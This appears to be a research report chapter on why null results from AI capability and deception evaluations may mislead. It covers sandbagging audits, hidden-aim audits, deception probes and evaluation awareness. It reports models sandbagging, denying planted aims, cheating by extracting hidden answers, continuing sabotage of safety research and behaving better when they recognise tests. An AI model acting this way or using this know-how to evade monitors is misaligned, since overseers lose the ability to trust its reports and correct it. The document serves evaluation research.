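The most direct remedy for refusals is for the developer to train a version of the model not to refuse, then test that version. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the parameters that let anyone run and modify the model, Wallace and colleagues at the company rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They found that this training need not harm the model's general abilities.

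The release version scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. After anti-refusal training and further training in biology, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could collect specialised data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Even after training within such an attacker's means, the model did worse on almost every test than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. In hacking, where gpt-oss had never refused, the extra training made little difference. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level in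 either field.

This is much better evidence than a low score from the release version, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may still not have reached the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple software around the model, although other researchers had done better with systems that divide the work among several agents. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

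A model can also comply with every request and still do badly because it hides an ability or deliberately underperforms. Outside testers often have no access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Kassianik and colleagues used the companies' ordinary commercial services, so they could conclude from Fable's result of zero only that its safeguards had worked.

### Plotting score against effort

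Testers can look for signs of a remaining gap by plotting the score against effort. If the score is still rising at the most effort tested, the test has not reached the model's limit. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the length of each until the score levels off, and showing readers that it has.

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep the curve is at the end:

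final slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model scores 60 percent with 25 million tokens and 63 percent with 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. McFadyen and colleagues count a slope below 1 as levelling off. By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

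Each model had five attempts at each exercise, or 355 in all, and under this strict criterion it would count as still improving if the last doubling of the budget added just two successes. The finding therefore shows that these tests had not reached the models' limits, but not how much further the scores would have risen.

A flat curve can be misleading too. On AISI's network attack, a plot of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 20 million tokens, even though some models could finish with 30 million. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning, because that curve can rise before any model finishes.

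The limit may also come from how testers let the model use its budget. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models levelled off within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten separate attempts and kept the best, the success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent. An attacker could gain as much only if they could recognise the best answer. Kang and colleagues' models would also have produced a flat curve, because a score cannot rise after a run has ended.

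A budget that was enough for one model may also be too small for the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. On the advanced mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. Testers who keep the same budget year after year may miss more of each new model's ability.

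### Leaving a safety margin

Because testers cannot be sure they have closed the gap, a developer can act at a score below the one it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and it considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

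In the invented example, the dangerous level was 50 tasks and the gap was 23 points. A margin of 23 would put the alarm at 27, and the model that scored 38 would trigger it. If the gap were the same for every model, this margin would catch every dangerous model without flagging any harmless ones.

But gaps vary. If they range from 5 to 35 points, a dangerous model that an attacker could get to 55 might score only 20 in the test, too low to trigger the alarm at 27. A harmless model that nobody could get above 40 might score 35 and trigger it. A margin of 35 would catch every dangerous model, but it would also flag some harmless models that nobody could get above 20.

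A wider margin is usually better for a developer worried about missing a dangerous model. It causes more false alarms, which barely weaken a null result but may lead the developer to delay a harmless model or add unnecessary safeguards. If alarms are too frequent, the developer may also be tempted to ignore them or narrow the margin.

The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on the biology questions, so no margin would have helped. The score would not have reached even a 1 percent alarm threshold. Because refusals and broken tools can reduce any score to zero, testers have to deal with them before they add a margin.

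### When testers outdo attackers

Real attackers also fail to draw out everything a model can do. Few have a safety institute's experience or a developer's training methods, so the best score experts can obtain may overstate what a model adds to present risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limitations of evaluations can make models look more useful in practice than they are, and "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

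Attackers may also get fewer chances than a test allows. Wei and colleagues note that a live website may lock an account after a few failed logins, whereas someone studying a program on their own computer can retry freely. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

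On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, but only 8.3 points when they did not. In hacking, an attacker can usually tell whether the attack worked, so a test with feedback is fairly realistic. In biology, a novice may have no quick way to check a model's advice, so a test with feedback could exaggerate the danger.

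This objection is sound, but it applies mainly to tests that find something. If a model succeeds only after experts have spent weeks on it, ordinary users may pose little risk for now, and a developer could reasonably report a separate score for a typical user. If the model fails even for the experts, less capable attackers will probably fail too, so strong elicitation makes a null result more informative.

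The objection is also weaker when people will have access to a model for a long time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers who will have no control over a model after release, as with open weights, should first test what others could elicit from it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, repeat its tests and restrict access. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and the best score anyone has obtained from the model can rise but not fall.

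Attackers do not need to do this work themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Suppose a typical attacker today could get the model in the invented example to solve 35 tasks, 3 fewer than the testers did. If a skilled programmer later publishes an improved version that solves 61, the gap for that attacker goes from −3 to 23 points, even though the attacker has become no more skilled.

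For open weights, the relevant actor is the most capable person likely to work on the model while it remains useful, and that person may use methods that nobody has invented yet. OpenAI's null result for gpt-oss applies only to a well-funded attacker using the methods of August 2025. Anyone who downloaded the weights then can now use every method published since.

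## Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

The only direct way to learn how often a test misses is to run it on cases known to be positive, because a low score or a detector that flags nothing does not show how much was missed. A planted case is a model or sample that researchers know has the hidden property, usually because they put it there, as the Houston laboratory did with its mock cases. The share of planted cases that a test finds is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of clean cases that it does not flag is an estimate of its specificity.

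A few planted cases cannot establish that a search has high sensitivity. If it finds two out of two, the same calculation that bounds a success rate after a run of failures shows with 95 percent confidence only that the sensitivity is above 22 percent. At the same confidence level, showing that it is above 90 percent requires finding 29 out of 29, and above 99 percent requires 299 out of 299.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

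A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. Some US agencies use it to screen employees for spying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an expert committee, considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The results depend on how suspicious someone's responses must look for them to fail.

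| Setting | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2 of 10 | 8,392 of 9,990 | 0.24 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Lenient | 8 of 10 | 9,951 of 9,990 | 0.80 | 1 in 1,245 |

Before the test, the chance that an employee was a spy was 1 in 1,000. A pass at the lenient setting barely changes that, while the suspicious setting fails 1,598 loyal employees in order to catch eight spies. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

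Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and was not arrested until 1994. His case shows that a spy can pass, but we can't calculate how often polygraphs miss spies from known cases alone, because nobody knows how many undiscovered spies have also passed.

Polygraph researchers plant cases, typically by having volunteers lie about a mock crime. A National Research Council committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy, and none tested ordinary screening for unknown offences. Volunteers in a mock crime also have little to lose. Polygraph practitioners argue that such studies therefore underestimate how well the test works on motivated people, but the committee found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence to support this.

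The committee thought the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in the field. Laboratory tests vary less than real ones, and spies, unlike most volunteers, have reason to learn how to beat the polygraph. In studies of real investigations, researchers often cannot independently establish who was lying. The committee concluded that the table's figures are based on a more accurate test than the evidence supports, and warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

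### Abilities hidden behind a password

AI researchers can plant an ability in a model and then hide it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, and then measure how much of it an elicitation method recovered without the password.

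Further training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When good demonstrations were unavailable but the researchers could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for such answers often recovered most of the performance.

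When the models learned to explain the mistakes in faulty code, no number of demonstrations fully restored the performance they reached with the password. Demonstrations that were often wrong also restored less performance, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. This seriously limits the method's use in dangerous-capability evaluations, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that few or no people have.

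### An auditing game with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to identify which models were hiding an ability, something Greenblatt and colleagues already knew about their own models. A red team prepared five models and password-locked two of them to underperform, Cedar on many kinds of test and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, although Baobab and Maple had odd habits, such as switching languages.

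In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but not train them. It classified only one model correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three harmless models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly.

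In the first phase, the blue team cleared one sandbagger and no harmless models. In the second, it cleared one of two sandbaggers and one of three harmless models, a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.33, or 1.5. Five models are far too few to show that the team's approval is evidence of sandbagging, as these results would imply if taken literally, and Taylor and colleagues say that they cannot estimate detection rates. The rules also rewarded extreme verdicts. In an easier practice game with five other models, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three harmless models, for a ratio of 0.5.

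The researchers studied ten detection methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Implausible or inconsistent mistakes | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and wrongly flagged harmless models |
| Varying the prompt | Unusual jumps in score | Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
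| Having the model write the user's messages | Self-incriminating text | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than harmless models |
| Deception detectors | Internal activity associated with lying | Indicated deception in Cedar, but failed on Oak and gave false alarms |
| Sandbagging detectors* | Internal activity associated with deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception detectors |
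| Adding noise to the model* | Scores that rise instead of falling | Larger gains on average where models sandbagged, but unreliable |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Suspicious concepts in the internal activity | Some promising signs, but unclear whether they would have changed the verdict |
| Training on one example of the same task | A large rise in score | Restored both sandbaggers' performance, but also improved some harmless models |
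| Training on a different task | A rise in score on the original test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | A rise in score | Improved neither sandbagger |

Training on one correct example of the same task was the best method, and it would probably have exposed Oak. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but in later analysis it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The training also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a rise in score did not prove sandbagging.

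This ambiguity matters little for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the testers need to know what the model can do, and the training revealed that whether or not the model had been sandbagging. It matters more for a deception evaluation because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

The absence of refusals is also limited evidence, because anti-refusal training doesn't always reveal hidden abilities. It worked on gpt-oss, which refused openly, but it didn't uncover the locked abilities in the auditing game. Some earlier researchers had more success, often with training data that more closely resembled the test.

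### Audits for hidden aims

Audits of deception can use planted cases too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered every user, some invented citations about AI safety, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

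The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied texts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

These figures give only a lower bound on the likelihood ratio, because the benchmark has no clean models and so cannot measure specificity. Specificity cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at least the miss rate, which is 0.42 for the best tool and 0.78 for the average audit of the hardest models. A failed audit would therefore lower a 20 percent prior to no less than 9.5 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second.

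The average also hides large differences between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of automated test conversations, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37. An auditor worried about one aim needs the detection rate for that aim, which may fall even when a tool makes other behaviours easier to find.

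The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably find more. People did better in at least one earlier game, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. A one-in-four miss rate would give a ratio of at least 0.25, but results from four teams examining the same model are weak evidence of how often people would find other hidden objectives.

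### Detectors that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that scores how likely a statement is to be deceptive, using the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes rather than the model's answers. Testers choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 percent of lies in a role-playing test, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 percent.

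The likelihood ratio of a silent probe is therefore 0.268 / 0.99, or 0.27, instead of 0.04 / 0.99, or 0.04. If the prior probability of deception were 20 percent, a silent probe would lower it to 6.3 percent instead of 1.0 percent. The correction reduced the detection rate by less than a quarter but made the estimated remaining risk about six times as high.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents reached 0.979, while the polygraph table assumes an AUROC of only 0.90. But the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs containing falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it allowed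 1 percent. Even with no false alarms, the likelihood ratios for silence from the probe would be 0.43 and 0.81. At the stricter threshold, silence is about as uninformative as a pass on the lenient polygraph.

Many tests of such detectors use models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or aim and deny it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. When balanced accuracy is 0.5, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the miss rate equals the specificity and the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 1.

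On the trained models, the median balanced accuracy of the corrected probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A detector based on answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and a new probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. At a specificity of 99 percent, the new probe would have a sensitivity of 31 percent and a ratio of about 0.70. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

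More training data and larger probes have since improved the results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations and tested them on eight models with planted aims, seven of them from the earlier study. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to a confession and a denial, did about as well as the probe on the median model.

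The eighth model shows how much a detection rate can depend on the setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally for users of the free service. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of the denials to free users. The absence of an alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.06 for business customers and 1 for free users. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe that it has the aim when it talks to a free user. If so, the probe may be working correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free service would learn nothing about the aim from the absence of an alarm.

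### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted cases applies to natural ones only if the test finds both about equally often. Researchers can't check this directly because they have no collection of highly capable models known to be scheming for reasons of their own. There are good arguments both that planted cases are easier to find and that they are harder.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because researchers usually create them with a short burst of narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that emerged over the whole of training might leave more diffuse traces. Researchers must also prove that the hidden property is there, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular. To show that a model is lying,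 researchers need a way to detect what it believes, so they can only plant lies that at least one method can expose.

It may also be easier to recover a hidden ability from a password-locked model than from a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. The goal-directed model might resist retraining, or behave well during training and underperform again afterwards. It might also recognise a detector test and lie in an obvious way.

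The AI Security Institute suggests that genuinely deceptive models could be easier to detect than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it. A natural sandbagger might have to work out when and how to fail, and a monitor could catch it by reading that reasoning. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the monitor that read Astra's reasoning missed most of its instructed sandbagging.

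Planted cases can also be harder for a lie detector because there may be no lie to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares an opossum that plays dead with a poker player who bluffs. Both mislead, but only the player acts because of what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. Whether or not a detector of deliberate deception flags such a model, the result does not show whether it would catch a schemer.

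Many planted models, including AuditBench's main set and both sandbaggers in the auditing game, are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues found that the original model, with nothing planted in it, gave false confessions to 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims and similar matters. A method that relies on a model's knowledge of itself might therefore fail on Llama but work on a more self-aware model.

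One remedy is to check whether a planted belief affects tasks that never mention it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender, female or male, and to deny knowing it. A model trained to believe the user was a woman used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence into French. In their newer set of models, the belief shaped 78 percent of responses to such unfamiliar tasks, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned a reflex.

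Another approach, taken by Hollinsworth and colleagues, is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues think this may help, but it still requires researchers to establish what the model believes, and it misses deception that uses true but misleading statements. They accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but object that nobody can yet test whether it does.

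The closest thing so far to a natural test uses political censorship. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions that such models are known to sometimes answer falsely. The researchers had not planted these falsehoods, yet their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is encouraging evidence that detectors can transfer from artificial lies to other lies. However, the researchers left out answers that were only partly false, and repeating an official position may be quite different from hiding a plan.

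Testers can include in the likelihood ratio their doubt about whether natural deception resembles the planted cases. Suppose there is an even chance that it resembles the role-played lies, of which the corrected probe catches 73.2 percent, and that otherwise the probe cannot distinguish it from honesty. The ratio is then the average of 0.27 and 1, or about 0.64, and if the probe flags nothing, a 20 percent prior falls to about 14 percent. If the testers had assumed that all deception resembled the role-played lies, they would have estimated 6.3 percent.

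Planting more role-played lies would make the 73.2 percent estimate more precise but would not reduce this doubt. Planting cases in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, would be more useful. If the detection rate stayed high across all of them, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar rate for natural cases. If the rate varied as widely as it did in AuditBench, a cautious developer would use the lowest one.

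## When the model can recognise the test

A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, much as a spy might have learned to beat a polygraph. In both cases, the deception that the testers are looking for affects whether they find it. This problem does not arise with evidence such as gunshot residue, which does not disappear because an investigator is about to look for it.

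Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Researchers call the awareness *verbalised* if the model mentions it in its reasoning or its answer, and *unverbalised* if the only signs are in the model's internal activity.

### Three possible models

Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, clumsily deceptive or skilfully deceptive, and that a test always catches the clumsy deceiver but never flags the other two.

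| The model is | Before the test | If the test finds nothing | If the test finds deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Clumsily deceptive | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skilfully deceptive | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Deceptive in either way | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Half of the deceptive models pass and all of the honest ones do, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. It lowers the probability of deception from two thirds to one half, but raises the probability of skilful deception from one third to one half. This is because the null result rules out a clumsy deceiver, whose one-third probability is then split equally between an honest model and a skilful deceiver. The odds between those two remain 1 to 1 because they were equally likely to pass.

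A developer who takes a null result as proof of safety overlooks the possibility that the model is a skilful deceiver. This mistake can be serious, because the expected harm from releasing the model may be higher after a null result than before it. If a skilful deceiver would do ten times as much harm as a clumsy one, the expected harm rises from 3.7 to 5 times the harm a clumsy one would do. It rises whenever a skilful deceiver would do more than twice as much harm as a clumsy one. The test is still worth running, since it lets the developer hold back a clumsy deceiver.

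The effect looks large when each starting probability is one third. If the starting probabilities are instead 90 percent for an honest model, 8 percent for a clumsy deceiver and 2 percent for a skilful one, a null result lowers the probability of deception from 10 to 2.2 percent and raises the probability of skilful deception only from 2 to 2.2 percent.

### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

The opposite mistake is to treat finding nothing as proof of guilt. On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage or espionage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he believed that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later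 connected this reasoning to the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay that quotes Dawes's account, replies that a secret network might well delay its sabotage, but that sabotage is even less likely if there is no network. The absence of sabotage therefore made a network less probable.

Suppose there was a 90 percent chance of no network, a 5 percent chance of an impatient one that would already have struck, and a 5 percent chance of a patient one. The silence rules out the impatient network, so the probability of any network falls from 10 to 5.3 percent. Warren could fairly have said that a patient network was still possible, but the silence gave him no reason to favour a patient network over none. Actual sabotage would have supported his view, so its absence had to count against it.

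Finding no misbehaviour can be a bad sign if even a model with nothing serious to hide would normally show some. METR (2026) came close to this argument in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

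Whether this repeats Warren's mistake depends on how often well-meaning models misbehave in tests. Suppose that 60 percent of them show some minor fault, while only 10 percent of careful deceivers do. A spotless record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25, and raises a 20 percent prior probability of deception to 36 percent. Warren had no reason to think that innocent people commit sabotage, whereas METR has some reason to expect faults in well-meaning models. Better training could also remove those faults, so a developer would need to know why they had disappeared. The reassurance that METR drew from Sol is also limited, because catching open cheating shows that OpenAI can catch clumsy misbehaviour but is weak evidence that it would catch skilful misbehaviour.

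### What a model notices and what it mentions

Testers most often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, which can understate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of the model for three working days. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, more often than either earlier model. When asked about a single test conversation, it recognised the test 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 and 12.5 percent for the other two. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at spotting evaluations but "not consistently forthright about this awareness".

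The choice of measure can change the estimated risk several times over. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Otherwise, the test catches it 90 percent of the time, and it never flags an honest model. If the deceptive model recognises 2.3 percent of tests, the likelihood ratio of a null result is 0.12, and a 20 percent prior falls to 2.9 percent. If it recognises 45.5 percent, the ratio is 0.51, and the same prior falls only to 11 percent. The 45.5 percent figure may itself be too low or too high. The institute's question prompted the model to think about testing, which it might not otherwise have done, but a deceptive model would have its own reasons to think about it.

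In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this awareness inside Llama 3.3 70B by training probes on its internal activity. They chose a probe trained on pairs of texts that differed only in whether the model answered yes or no when asked if it was being evaluated. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random probe. When applied to four sets of prompts from deception tests, it classified 37 percent of one set as test-like, and 81, 94 and 100 percent of the others.

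This suggests that many deception tests look artificial to a model, but not that the model behaves differently as a result. The probe may also rely partly on superficial features, since the prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic found unverbalised awareness in a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at a rate of 6.5 percent and verbalised awareness at 0.8 percent. Some methods for detecting unverbalised awareness use a second AI model to describe the first one's internal activity in words. The second model might infer from the scenario that it is a test, so figures from these methods can overstate how often the first model recognised it.

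### How testers word their null results

Apollo tested Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment of it. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. According to the system card, Apollo gave no assessment because it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which would have taken a long time to develop. Apollo also endorsed a summary stating that nobody should treat its work as "evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

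Taken literally, that wording means the result has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is slightly too strong. Finding egregious misalignment would have counted against the model, so finding none must count a little in its favour. But Apollo had no way to tell how little, and declining to give an assessment was better than letting readers conclude from a few days without such a finding that the model was safe.

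Apollo Research's web page *A Science of Scheming* reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes this finding and also reports low deception rates for the model. The high evaluation awareness makes those low rates weaker evidence about how the model behaves outside tests.

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card that Apollo did not find evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models. Apollo had worded its finding on GPT-5.5 in almost the same way. A series of such comparisons could conceal a gradual rise in risk. For example, testers might not consider a 20 percent increase substantial, but after five such increases a model would be about 2.5 times as risky as the one they started from. Apollo reduced this danger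 by comparing Sol with several earlier models instead of only the latest.

Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The system card cautions that this could mean Sol is less aware of tests or only that it shows its awareness less. In one assessment of sandbagging, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 percent of samples, which would make the test harder for it to game.

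| Model and tester | Wording of the result | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo | Not "evidence for or against" alignment | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AISI | "no instances of research sabotage" | A count, for the tasks tried |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo | No evidence of "substantially higher risk" | A comparison with earlier models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | "initial evidence against" a strong tendency to explicit sabotage | A modest reduction in risk |

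A hurried reader could summarise all four as "testers found no serious problem". The last comes closest to describing a likelihood ratio, but none includes an estimate of how often the test would have missed a deceptive model.

### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second AI model simulated the users and the output of the software tools.

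Earlier simulations of this kind often contained suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output, so Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The Claude models could then hardly tell the simulation from real use on ordinary programming tasks. The best model chose correctly between the two 62 percent of the time, and most scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive.

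Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. They argue that the second kind undermines a test less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. This is a good argument as long as the model has no other way to tell tests from real use, because a model that treats every sensitive task as a probable test would also behave well on real tasks.

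The researchers found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a few conversations, but human reviewers checked some of them and judged each of those a false alarm. With no confirmed cases, the team had difficulty tuning the judge, and the study gives no detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so they had little chance of seeing any such mention.

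A follow-up, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer models in 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. If each scenario were one independent trial, this would rule out a sabotage rate above about 1 percent, but only in situations that all four models could reliably identify as tests when asked.

The institute therefore added a test in which the model takes over work that already contains the beginnings of sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the history included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning discussed sabotage while its output looked benign. This situation may never arise in real use, and the institute does not know whether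 models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it. But because some models sometimes fail this test, it can distinguish between models that all pass the simpler one.

OpenAI makes its tests somewhat less artificial by replaying real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the last reply. Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in these replays, but it did so far more often in some conventional tests. OpenAI suggests treating tests with such reasoning much like tests whose questions the model saw during training. Replays are limited because ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do anything catastrophic.

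### Suppressing the awareness

Testers can also remove a model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when the researchers removed passages about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages into other reasoning. The change in both directions is good evidence that awareness of the test affected o3's behaviour.

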